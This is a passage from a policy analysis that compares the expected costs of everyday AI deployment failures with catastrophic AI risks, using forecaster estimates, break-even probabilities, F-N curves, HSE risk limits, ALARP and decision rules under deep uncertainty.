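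### Forecasters' record on AI progress

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute checked them in 2025 and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. On four measures, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the subject experts 24.6%. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025.

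The biosecurity specialists made a similar mistake. Most did not expect a model to match the virologists on the laboratory test until 2030 or later. Testing showed that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, so their higher estimate of 1.5% a year already applied when the institute published it.

This record weakens the case for preferring the lowest estimates just because superforecasters made them, since they did worse than the experts on AI. It gives only limited support to the highest estimates, because a forecaster who is wrong about when a model will solve olympiad problems can still be right that people will prevent it from doing great harm. The institute found no clear relationship between accuracy on the short-term questions and opinions about long-term risk. The absence of a catastrophe since 2022 doesn't show who is right either, because even a 0.35% chance of one by 2030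 means that it probably won't happen.

The Delphi panel will face a clearer test. Under business as usual, it gave 18 risks a probability of at least 10% and the other six at least 5%, so the expected number that reach the catastrophic level by 2030 is at least 2.1, whether or not the risks are linked. If none does, that would be only mild evidence against the panel, because linked risks could easily all fail to happen together. The researchers would also need to decide how to count a loss that builds up over five years, and whether governments had carried on as usual.

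### Rules for using expert probabilities

These results suggest six working rules for an analyst who has to put a catastrophe probability into a calculation.

1. State the event along with the number. "A 21.5% chance of catastrophe" is unusable without the $100 billion threshold, the five-year period and the assumption of no new safeguards. For a yearly comparison, 21.5% over five years becomes about 4.7% a year.
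2. Compare risks within one panel before comparing panels. The ratio between dangerous capabilities and false information is more informative than either figure alone, especially if the same people rated both.
3. Keep opposing groups separate. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, and the geometric mean is 1.5%, but neither group believes either number. An analyst who uses an average should say how likely each group is to be right.
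4. Do not add the probabilities of overlapping risks, or multiply them as if they were independent.
5. Record the date and the conditions. The Delphi panel finished in November 2025, before the intrusion into Hugging Face, and the tournament ended before the release of ChatGPT. A forecast that depends on a capability needs updating as soon as a model has it.
6. Run the decision with the lowest and the highest credible estimates. If both lead to the same choice, the dispute between forecasters does not matter for that decision. If they lead to different choices, the analyst should report that the decision depends on whom one believes, and look for evidence on the particular step where the two sides part.

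## Comparing the two risks on one scale

The yearly cost of deployment failures, a sum of money, cannot be compared directly with the probability of a catastrophe. The simplest way to connect them is to ask how likely a catastrophe would have to be for its expected loss to equal that of deployment failures.

### The break-even probability

If deployment failures cost *D* a year and a catastrophe would cost *L*, the expected losses are equal when the yearly chance of a catastrophe is

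*p* = *D* / *L*

This is the *break-even probability*. If the true chance is higher, catastrophe is the larger risk. If it is lower, deployment failures are.

Assume that deployment failures cost $20 billion a year. That is well above the earlier estimates that treated unrecorded failures as small, and it leaves room for scams and other deliberate misuse. At $10 million per life, the results are:

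| Catastrophe | Cost | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| Financial loss only | $100 billion | 20% |
| 1 million deaths | $10 trillion | 0.2% |
| Death of everyone alive | $80 quadrillion | about 1 in 4 million |

Doubling the cost of deployment failures would only double these probabilities, but the choice of catastrophe changes them by a factor of 800,000. Two people can therefore agree on every figure for deployment failures and still rank the two risks differently because they have different catastrophes in mind.

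The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, or about 4.7% a year at a constant rate. If that catastrophe means a $100 billion loss, the expected loss is $4.7 billion a year, about a quarter of what deployment failures cost. If it means 1 million deaths, the expected loss is about $470 billion a year, more than 20 times the cost of deployment failures. The survey counted both outcomes as catastrophic, so we can't tell from its estimate which risk has the larger expected loss.

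However, catastrophic risk would rank first if even a small share of catastrophes were deadly. At a probability of 4.7% a year, the two risks are equal when the average catastrophe costs about $420 billion. If every catastrophe were one of the two kinds above, only about 3% would have to be deadly to reach that average. Someone who accepts the experts' figure but ranks deployment failures first must therefore believe that nearly all catastrophes would be financial, which is harder to defend than rejecting the figure.

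### Lower probabilities and larger deployment losses

The next table repeats the calculation with lower probabilities, and with deployment failures costing $20 billion or an assumed $100 billion a year. The event tree is the one used earlier, which relies on assumed figures and includes only the risk that AI adds. The tournament figures are the forecasts for 2030, spread over eight years.

| Estimate | Chance per year | Size | Expected loss per year | Larger risk if deployment costs $20 billion | Larger risk if it costs $100 billion |
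|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, financial loss | 4.7% | $100 billion | $4.7 billion | Deployment | Deployment |
| Survey, deaths | 4.7% | 1 million deaths | $470 billion | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Event tree for a biological attack | 1 in 20,000 | 10 million deaths | $5 billion | Deployment | Deployment |
| Tournament, superforecasters | 1 in 80,000 | 800 million deaths | $100 billion | Catastrophe | Equal |
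| Tournament, AI experts | about 1 in 2,300 | 800 million deaths | $3.5 trillion | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |

The superforecasters' probability is the lowest in the table, but the expected loss it implies is not, because their question concerned such a large event. At $10 million per life, that loss is $100 billion a year, even though people who call the risk of an AI catastrophe negligible often cite forecasts like this one.

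The event tree gives a much smaller figure partly because it covers only one path to catastrophe. A fair comparison would need a tree for every important path, or a forecast that covers them all.

### Exceedance curves

Two very different risks can have the same total. An *exceedance curve* shows the difference by plotting each size of harm against the yearly frequency of events at least that large. When harm is measured in deaths, engineers call this an *F-N curve*, where *F* is the yearly frequency of events that kill *N* or more people.

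To draw both risks on one graph, an analyst can follow these steps:

1. List the events of each kind, with a yearly frequency and a size in the same unit.
2. Sort each list from largest to smallest and add up the frequencies on the way down. The running total at each size is the frequency of events at least that large.
3. Plot size along the horizontal axis and the running total up the vertical axis. Use logarithmic scales on both, since the values range from thousands of events a year to one in many thousands of years.

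In the example below, all the frequencies are assumed. Deployment failures come in five sizes, from $10,000 to $1 trillion, and each size has an expected loss of $4 billion a year. Model-level catastrophes come in two sizes, $10 trillion and $1 quadrillion (1 million and 100 million deaths), and each size has an expected loss of $10 billion a year. Each kind of risk therefore has a total expected loss of $20 billion a year.

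| Harm of at least | Deployment failures | Model-level catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | about 404,000 a year | once in 990 years |
| $1 million | about 4,040 a year | once in 990 years |
| $100 million | about 40 a year | once in 990 years |
| $10 billion | once in 2.5 years | once in 990 years |
| $1 trillion | once in 250 years | once in 990 years |
| $10 trillion | never | once in 990 years |
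| $1 quadrillion | never | once in 100,000 years |

On a graph, the deployment curve starts high and falls steadily, while the catastrophe curve starts low and stays flat until $10 trillion. They cross between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. An insurer that pays at most $50 million per claim would face almost entirely deployment failures, while a government worried about events a country could not recover from would face only model-level risk. The government would also have little chance to learn from experience, since there is a 95% chance that 50 years would pass without a catastrophe.

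The curve also contains the total, because

expected loss = ∫ *F*(*x*) d*x*

where *F*(*x*) is the yearly frequency of harm of at least *x*. An event raises the curve at every size up to its own, so it adds its frequency times its size to the area underneath. The eye cannot judge this area on logarithmic scales, so the analyst still has to calculate it.

If one risk's curve is above the other's at every size, that risk has the larger expected loss and is also worse on any other measure that counts more harm as worse. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on how bad one large event is compared with several small ones that do the same total harm. Suppose a loss ten times as large counts as 12.6 times as bad (harm to the power of 1.1). The model-level risk then scores 3.3 times as high as deployment failures, although their expected losses are equal. With a power of 0.9, deployment failures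 score 4.8 times as high as the model-level risk.

Regulators disagree about whether to give large accidents this extra weight. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, preferred plain expected deaths in its now-withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* because research had questioned the extra weighting. But it wrote that guidance for chemical plants, and the case for extra weight is stronger for losses that would destroy the means of recovery.

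The graph should show an uncertainty band around each curve. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe of $10 trillion or more were 4.7% instead of about 0.1%, the catastrophe curve would rise almost fiftyfold and cross the deployment curve somewhere between $10 billion and $1 trillion.

### Limits on tolerable risk

Choosing the option with the lowest expected loss sets no upper limit on risk, because a large enough benefit can justify any danger. Many regulators therefore also set a limit. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions. HSE normally considers an activity unacceptable, whatever its benefits, if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year. It regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. A risk between the two is tolerable if the operator keeps it as low as reasonably practicable.

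Under these limits, whether the risk from AI is tolerable depends on the estimate used. Spread evenly over 8 billion people, a 4.7% yearly chance of 1 million deaths gives each person a risk of about 1 in 170,000 a year, which is in the tolerable region. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk is the same as the yearly chance of extinction. The tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, or about 1 in 2,600 a year at a constant rate, which is unacceptable. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is tolerable.

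An average can also hide a risk that falls on a few people. Gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Britain in the late 1990s, which is below HSE's lowest limit. HSE acted anyway, because some landlords skipped cheap safety checks and left their tenants in more danger than the rest of the population. Deployment failures can also concentrate harm in this way, as when the Dutch and Australian benefits systems severely harmed the families they wrongly accused but did little harm to the average citizen.

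Limits on individual risk do not address disasters that kill many people at once, so HSE has a separate limit for those. It considers the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk from a group of industrial plants to be barely tolerable after improvements.

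HSE's guidance for chemical sites extends this point into a line on the F-N graph, where an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. The limit for 1 million deaths would then be 1 in 100 million a year. The survey's 4.7% is nearly 5 million times that limit, and the superforecasters' estimate for 800 million deaths is about a million times the limit for an event of that size. Even the event tree's added risk is 50,000 times too high. Because every estimate is so far over the limit, it doesn't help in choosing between them, and HSE warns that it may not be valid for risks other than major industrial sites. Some deployment failures would also exceed it. For example, a hypothetical medical system that killed 50 people in one event once a century would be 50 times over the limit.

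AI has no agreed limits on acceptable risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that arms-race reasoning has taken their place and lowered safety standards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one company 7% for setting a risk tolerance, because its safety policy describes dangerous capabilities but doesn't specify how much risk the company will accept. The paper recommends stating a maximum probability and severity for each kind of risk.

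In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue above all that risk limits could bring companies' conduct into line with society's concerns, because they refer directly to harm. A limit in deaths or dollars can also apply equally to different risks. A company that sets one in advance cannot wait to see how large a risk is and then call it acceptable, though it can still produce a conveniently low estimate. Because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk limits to help decide which capabilities should trigger safeguards, and then base most decisions on tests of those capabilities. They think regulators have more right than companies to set the limits.

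### As low as reasonably practicable

The rule for the middle region, usually shortened to ALARP, comes from British law. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes, the Court of Appeal held that a mine owner may leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

HSE's guidance for chemical sites turns this into two questions for an operator: what more could you do to reduce the risk, and why have you not done it? Suppose an airline could prevent $40,000 of losses by paying $50,000 a year to send every question about bereavement fares to a clerk. The airline would refuse if it simply compared costs and benefits. Under ALARP it would probably have to pay, because a cost 1.25 times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate.

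The same test works for a catastrophe. Suppose a safeguard would lower the yearly chance of 1 million deaths by 1 in 100,000. It would then save an expected 10 lives a year, worth $100 million. HSE's guidance mentions a suggested ceiling of ten times the benefit for the most serious tolerable risks. On that basis, a developer would have to spend up to $1 billion a year on the safeguard.

ALARP lets a regulator act on both kinds of risk without first deciding which is larger. Critics cited by Koessler and colleagues say that it is vague, encourages excessive caution and holds back innovation. They are right that it is vague. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, from HSE, reports that the guidelines require gross disproportion but do not define "gross". It suggests looking at what others did in comparable circumstances, but AI developers have few comparable cases. Applying ALARP also requires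 estimating how much a safeguard would reduce the risk, which is especially hard for catastrophes.

### When nobody agrees on the probabilities

Decision theorists use the term *deep uncertainty* when experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on which model to use to estimate them. Several decision rules for this situation don't require settling on one probability. In the following example, which uses assumed costs, a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and its yearly chance is either 1 in 10,000 or the survey's 4.7%. A government can do nothing, spend $10 billion a year to halve the chance, or spend $200 billion a year to eliminate it. The table gives spending plus expected loss for each choice.

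| Choice | If the chance is 1 in 10,000 | If the chance is 4.7% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $1 billion | $470 billion | $270 billion |
| Halve the chance | $10.5 billion | $245 billion | $45 billion |
| Remove the chance | $200 billion | $200 billion | $199 billion |

The *maximin* rule picks the option with the least bad worst case, which here means spending $200 billion to remove the catastrophic risk. It ignores how plausible the worst case is. The answer would be the same even if only one expert in a thousand believed the 4.7% estimate and the safeguard cost $240 billion.

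Under *minimax regret*, the government compares each option with the best choice for the same probability, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. If it spends $200 billion and the chance is only 1 in 10,000, it spends $199 billion more than it needed to. Halving the chance is never more than $45 billion worse than the best choice, so the government would choose that option under this rule.

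A third approach looks for a choice that holds up under a wide range of beliefs. Halving the chance has the lowest expected cost for anyone who gives the 4.7% figure between a 4% and an 81% chance of being right. Two people could therefore support the same policy even if one gives the figure a 10% chance of being right and the other gives it 70%. This often makes the approach the most useful of the three in a political dispute, but it only works if somebody has thought of a good middle option.

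Regulators usually apply caution less formally. HSE's policy is to require stricter measures when uncertainty is greater, especially if the harm would be irreversible or affect future generations. Its staff are told not to treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is none, although they may draw some reassurance if thorough, repeated searches find nothing. HSE also acknowledges that decisions based on unrealistic worst cases cause needless alarm and expense.

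Model-level risks have less certain probabilities than deployment failures, and their harm is harder to reverse, so a cautious rule gives them more weight. However, safeguards can also cause harm, for example by delaying a useful medical product. A rule that applies caution only to the AI system is therefore biased towards adopting the safeguard.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

The most serious objection to expected loss is that it lets a tiny probability of a vast harm outweigh every other concern. In the first table, a 1 in 4 million chance of extinction matched the expected loss from all deployment failures. If extinction also prevented an assumed 10 quadrillion future lives, a 1 in 5 trillion chance would match it. Nobody can distinguish such a chance from zero, so anyone seeking money for a cause could claim that their cause might prevent extinction.

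The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for Pascal's wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. Pascal thinks he is almost certainly lying, but the mugger can keep raising the promised reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value, even if there is only a tiny chance that he is honest.

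Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) discuss the same difficulty in safety engineering in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They write that if releasing a model carried even a negligible chance of ending humanity, the severity would appear to be infinite. They suggest using ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which would let a developer stop when the cost of further precautions becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But ALARP only helps once someone has put a finite value on the harm, because no finite cost is out of proportion to an infinite benefit.

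One reply is that the estimates for AI are not tiny. Superforecasters put the yearly chance of extinction from AI at about 200 times the break-even figure of 1 in 4 million, and AI experts put it at about 1,500 times that figure. People take ordinary precautions against risks of that size. This answers the charge that concern about AI depends on an arithmetic trick, but only for those who trust the forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such forecasts too unreliable for policy.

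Another reply is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, a risk that such a man disregards. But whether a risk falls below the cut-off depends on the period considered. The superforecasters' estimate is below Buffon's cut-off for one year, at about 1 in 20,000, but well above it for the period up to 2100, at about 1 in 260. A company could also split one unacceptable risk into many that each fall below the cut-off.

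One can instead cap the harm. With an assumed cap of $500 trillion, about the size of the world's private wealth, the break-even probability for extinction rises from 1 in 4 million to 1 in 25,000. This removes most of the problem, but at $10 million per life, 50 million deaths reach the cap. Further deaths would add nothing to the calculated harm, which few people would accept.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021) that any theory for ranking risky options has at least one of three unwelcome implications. Either it is right to accept almost certain loss for a tiny chance of a vast enough gain, or it is sometimes right to refuse an enormous gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

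For policy, the most useful reply is to require some evidence that a proposed safeguard would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe and not raise it, for instance by shifting development to less careful developers. A mugger's promise gives no reason to think that handing over the wallet will help more than keeping it. When the direction of a proposal's effect is unknown, multiplying that effect by a vast harm gives a vast number that could be positive or negative. This test rules out many speculative proposals, but not those that block a known step toward catastrophe, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

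### Common errors

Comparing a five-year probability with one year's losses can reverse the ranking. The survey's 21.5% chance of a $100 billion loss over five years works out to an expected loss of $4.7 billion a year, which is less than the $20 billion a year for deployment failures. Without converting to a yearly figure, the expected loss is $21.5 billion, which would rank the catastrophic risk higher.

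Limits from other industries need the same care with units. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), Neil Thompson of MIT FutureTech says that nuclear power and aviation would treat a 10% risk as intolerable. The US aviation limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for each type of failure. Assuming airlines fly 100 million hours a year, that limit allows about one such failure every ten years, or roughly a 10% chance each year. The percentages alone therefore don't show that Thompson is right, though he may well be. The main difference is in severity, since an airliner carries a few hundred people and the survey's top level starts at 1 million deaths.

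A related error is to compare a yearly total with a limit for a single event. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate the yearly harm that AI adds to cybercrime and compare it with the $1 billion limit in California's law, which applies to one incident. They acknowledge the mismatch.

Analysts also confuse *gross* risk, all the harm in which AI plays a part, with *added* risk, the harm that would not have happened without it. Anterola and colleagues calculate the added harm from each type of attack as

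*N*₁*P*₁*h*₁ − *N*₀*P*₀*h*₀

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* the chance that one succeeds and *h* the harm if it does, with AI (1) and without it (0). Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year without AI, succeed in 10% of them, and do $5 million of damage each time. The total is $500 million. If AI raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 15%, the total becomes $1.125 billion, of which AI added $625 million.

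The result depends heavily on which figure for cybercrime losses is used. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024. Assuming AI adds 5% to losses, the extra harm would be $25 billion on the first figure, which is above the $20 billion assumed for deployment failures, but only $0.8 billion on the second.

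Comparing the gross risk of one with the added risk of the other is just as misleading. In the event tree, the added risk of catastrophe is $5 billion a year, compared with a gross risk of $20 billion for deployment failures. But if we assume that people and older software would have caused 80% of those failures anyway, AI added only $4 billion, and the catastrophic risk is slightly larger.

The baseline can also move, because some companies measure a new model's added risk against models that are already available. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the total risk can then rise without anyone noticing. If each of ten successive models adds 5% to the risk of the one before, each increase looks minor, but the total risk rises by 63%.

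Double counting is easiest to miss when one event has several costs. The value of a statistical life already includes what people would pay to keep their future income, so adding the lost earnings of the dead counts that income twice. An AI-assisted attack on a bank may also be listed twice, as fraud under deployment failures and as a cyberattack under model-level risks, so events that fit both categories need their own line here too.

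## Dividing money and attention between the two risks

The best use of a government's next dollar depends less on which risk is larger than on *marginal value*, the harm that the next unit of money or work would prevent.

Suppose two risks each have an expected loss of $20 billion a year, the figure assumed earlier for deployment failures, and $10 million would cut the first by 0.5% or the second by 0.05%. The money would avert $100 million of expected harm if spent on the first risk, but only $10 million if spent on the second. The second risk would have to be ten times as large, at $200 billion a year, for the money to do as much good there.

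### What can reverse the answer

The cheapest fixes usually come first, so returns fall as spending rises. Suppose each further $10 million removes 0.5% of the remaining first risk. After about $4.6 billion, only $2 billion of the original $20 billion remains, and the next $10 million averts $10 million, the same as it would on the second risk. After $6 billion, the next $10 million averts only about $5 million, so it is better spent on the second risk, although it would only break even there.

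Analysts who cannot estimate such percentages often look at how much others already spend. If the harm averted grows with the logarithm of spending, each doubling of a budget averts the same amount, and the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the budget. Suppose companies and governments spend $10 billion a year on preventing deployment failures and $200 million on preventing catastrophes. Even if doubling the deployment budget averted ten times as much harm as doubling the catastrophe budget, the next dollar would do five times as much good against catastrophes. This shortcut fails when a budget is small because nobody has a promising project to fund, since extra money may then achieve almost nothing.

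Irreversibility can also change the answer. Suppose the second risk is a 0.2% yearly chance of a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion, so the expected loss is $20 billion a year. If the catastrophe also permanently lowered the world's output by $3 trillion a year, that would add $100 trillion to the loss in today's money, at a discount rate of 3%. The total loss is then 11 times as large, so the same $10 million averts $110 million in expected losses, more than it would avert if spent on the first risk. Harm from ordinary failures can also be permanent for the victims, but the company can usually correct the product afterwards.

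The percentages are the weakest part of the calculation. An airline can measure a fix's effect by sending half of its bereavement enquiries to a clerk and comparing the errors. Nobody can run such a trial on pandemics, so the 0.05% would have to come from an event tree or expert judgement. If the true figure were anywhere between 0.005% and 0.5%, the $10 million would avert between $1 million and $100 million. In the original example, the first risk would still rank higher or tie, so even a hundredfold range doesn't necessarily change the decision.

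### Who already has a reason to act

Public money does the most good where nobody else has a reason to act. Companies already bear part of the cost of frequent failures, because customers leave, courts award damages and insurers raise premiums. The part that falls on outsiders is an *externality*, and a company that considers only its own costs will spend too little on preventing it.

Nearly all the harm from an AI catastrophe falls on people outside the company responsible. If a company worth $500 billion has a model that could cause a $10 trillion catastrophe, its owners can lose at most $500 billion, or 5% of the damage. A safeguard that lowers the yearly chance of the catastrophe by 1 in 10,000 is worth $1 billion a year to the world but at most $50 million to the owners. Insurers add little pressure because they cap their payouts.

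The owners and staff could also die in a pandemic, which gives them a personal reason to be careful, but competition weakens that reason. A company that delays a model bears all the losses from the delay but gets only a small part of the benefit, and a rival may release a similar model anyway.

This suggests that companies should deal with everyday failures and governments with catastrophes, as long as the victims of everyday failures can recover their losses. Air Canada's passenger won about C$650 in damages at a British Columbia tribunal that handles small claims cheaply and online. If another airline's chatbot costs each misinformed customer $500 and only 1 in 50 claims the money back, the airline pays an average of $10 per error and has no financial reason to spend $20 on preventing one. It bears 2% of the harm, a smaller share than the AI company in the last example.

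Some victims struggle to get compensation. The man in Indore who lost about $2,000 to a cloned voice would first have to find the thief. Job applicants may never learn that faulty software rejected them. Australia's government ran Robodebt itself, so it had no customers to lose, and many victims got their money back only after years of litigation. Large companies can also struggle to recover their losses. Delta Air Lines put its losses from the CrowdStrike outage at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers argued that the contract limited its liability to single-digit millions.

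A legislature can often correct this without spending much, by setting up cheap tribunals, allowing collective lawsuits or making liability clearer. For example, EU product liability rules that expressly cover software will apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. They compensate people for injury, property damage and lost data, but not for being unfairly rejected for a job. Liability does much less to prevent catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Governments must therefore rely more on rules that apply before any harm occurs, and on their own spending.

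### How much governments should pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify spending much more to prevent catastrophes. Governments already use this kind of analysis for road safety and pollution, and the argument doesn't depend on giving great weight to future generations.

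"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" describes a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States up to $400 billion and lower the risk over a decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill all 330 million Americans, a reduction of that size would save an expected 330,000 lives. At $10 million per life, those lives are worth $3.3 trillion, about eight times the cost. The package would break even if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 8,000.

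Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument to one based on future generations, which would justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today to prevent extinction. They think voters would reject such a policy but accept one based on cost-benefit analysis, and that this would still reduce the risk by almost as much.

The argument is persuasive about the value of reducing the risk but weaker on whether spending would reduce it. Nobody has shown that $400 billion would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If it achieved a tenth of that, the benefit would be $330 billion and the package would fail the test. The calculation also gives an average for the whole package. The first $10 billion might produce most of the benefit, in which case the government should fund only that part.

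Governments also have an externality problem, because preventing a global catastrophe helps every country but each government mainly counts the benefit to its own citizens. For New Zealand, with about 5 million people, the same reduction in risk is worth $50 billion, far less than the package costs. Most countries therefore have reason to wait for another country to pay, and even the United States would ignore about 96% of the people it protected.

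### Where the effort goes now

Nobody publishes a reliable total of what companies and governments spend on each kind of risk, but counts of research papers are a partial substitute. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Ilan Strauss and colleagues examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, drawn from 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. They compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities.

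The companies increasingly concentrated their research on aligning and testing models before release, and gave less attention to problems after release, such as bias. Strauss and colleagues found large gaps in research on health care, finance, misinformation, addictive features, invented answers and copyright. They recommend giving outside researchers more access to data on how people use AI products.

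These results only partly support the complaint that companies neglect deployment failures. Work on alignment and testing can also reduce everyday mistakes, so not all of it should count as work on catastrophic risk. Companies may also fix faults in their products without writing papers about them.

Academic research on AI safety, by contrast, was not mainly about doomsday. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* describes a review of 383 peer-reviewed papers on the subject published up to November 2023. The papers covered very diverse risks, and only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction. The review excludes work that companies publish without peer review, and most of the papers appeared before the recent growth in spending on AI.

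Companies' published safety policies are almost entirely about catastrophes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined the policies of 12 developers and found that they tend to focus on preset categories, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also scored the policies against risk management standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

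Most companies scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and for loss of control they typically described open research questions instead of safeguards. A policy about catastrophes is therefore poor evidence that a company spends much on preventing them. The omission of ordinary failures from these policies doesn't show neglect either, since companies wrote them for extreme risks and may handle other faults elsewhere.

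The EU is applying its rules on general-purpose AI models before its rules on high-risk uses. Duties for developers of these models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. An amending law postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

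For 16 months, the Commission can fine the developer of a very capable model for failing to assess its most serious risks, while an employer that uses a badly tested hiring system faces no penalty under the postponed duties. People harmed by faulty hiring systems therefore have to wait longer for rules designed to prevent the faults, but this doesn't prove that the EU cares more about catastrophes. The technical standards for high-risk uses were late, some duties for general-purpose models concern matters such as copyright, and discrimination and data protection laws still apply to the employer.

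Other governments have gaps in preparedness that affect both kinds of risk. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed how prepared 24 countries were by the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Without such reports, officials cannot count everyday failures accurately and may miss the warning signs of a larger failure.

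### Narayanan and Kapoor on underinvestment

In October 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that society spends far too little on catastrophic and systemic risks, including those that AI makes worse. But they also said that warnings of human extinction by AI are sincere but mistaken, and do more harm than good.

Pandemics are the main example given of underinvestment. In 2019, shortly before Covid-19, an expert board convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people. The board put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries. At $2 for each of 8 billion people, that is $16 billion a year. At an assumed $2 million per life, which allows for lower values in poorer countries, 50 million deaths would cost $100 trillion. Preparation would therefore pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance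 of such a pandemic by about 1 in 6,000.

Narayanan and Kapoor blame the lack of preparation on voters, who reward politicians more for relief after a disaster than for preventing one. In 2009, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters did this even though, by their estimate, $1 spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. Narayanan and Kapoor say cybersecurity may be in a worse state because its experts rarely model failures that could take down much of the internet. They also consider slow damage that never produces a single shocking event, such as news sites losing readers who now take their questions to chatbots.

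Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as an amplifier of existing risks, so they would spend on public health and computer security, and they object to treating biological risk as an alignment problem. Narayanan explains part of the reasoning in Mounk's July 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*. He calls existential threats a valid subject of research, but expects so many bottlenecks between new capabilities and their effects that major change will take decades. Breakthrough Journal similarly expects the necessary measures to be closer at hand and less sweeping than either side of the debate suggests.

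Narayanan and Kapoor complain that warnings crowd out better-supported concerns. When the attacks by AI agents in summer 2026 became public, they got far less coverage than the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that in Gallup polls, only about half a percent of Americans name AI or computer technology as the country's most important problem. They say many people express concern about AI when asked, but few rank it above other issues.

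Scott Alexander (2026) defends the warnings in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without ties to a company. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. Alexander mainly argues against the theory that companies invented the danger for profit or to distract from present harm. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject that theory, so the survey is relevant to them only as evidence that many researchers think the danger is real. They would still consider its numbers too unreliable to base policy on.

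A more direct disagreement is about speed. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor set out their differences with the *AI 2027* forecasters, who expect AI to transform the world within about a decade and progress to speed up sharply once AI systems automate AI research. If the forecasters are right, society will have much less time to adapt than Narayanan expects, and better hospitals and networks will not be enough.

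People who lean towards the slower view may still have reason to pay for precautions in case the faster one is right. Suppose someone gives the fast view a 10% chance of being right, and a programme to contain advanced models would cost $1 billion a year. If the fast view is right, the programme would lower the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. The expected benefit is then $2 billion a year, twice the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the 10% is invented, or that the programme would do harm by diverting effort from measures that work. The second reply depends on whether concern about extinction displaces other concerns.

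### The distraction experiments

Political scientists at the University of Zurich tested this on ordinary people. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants, who lived in the United States and the United Kingdom, according to SciTechDaily's *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025). The researchers registered their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

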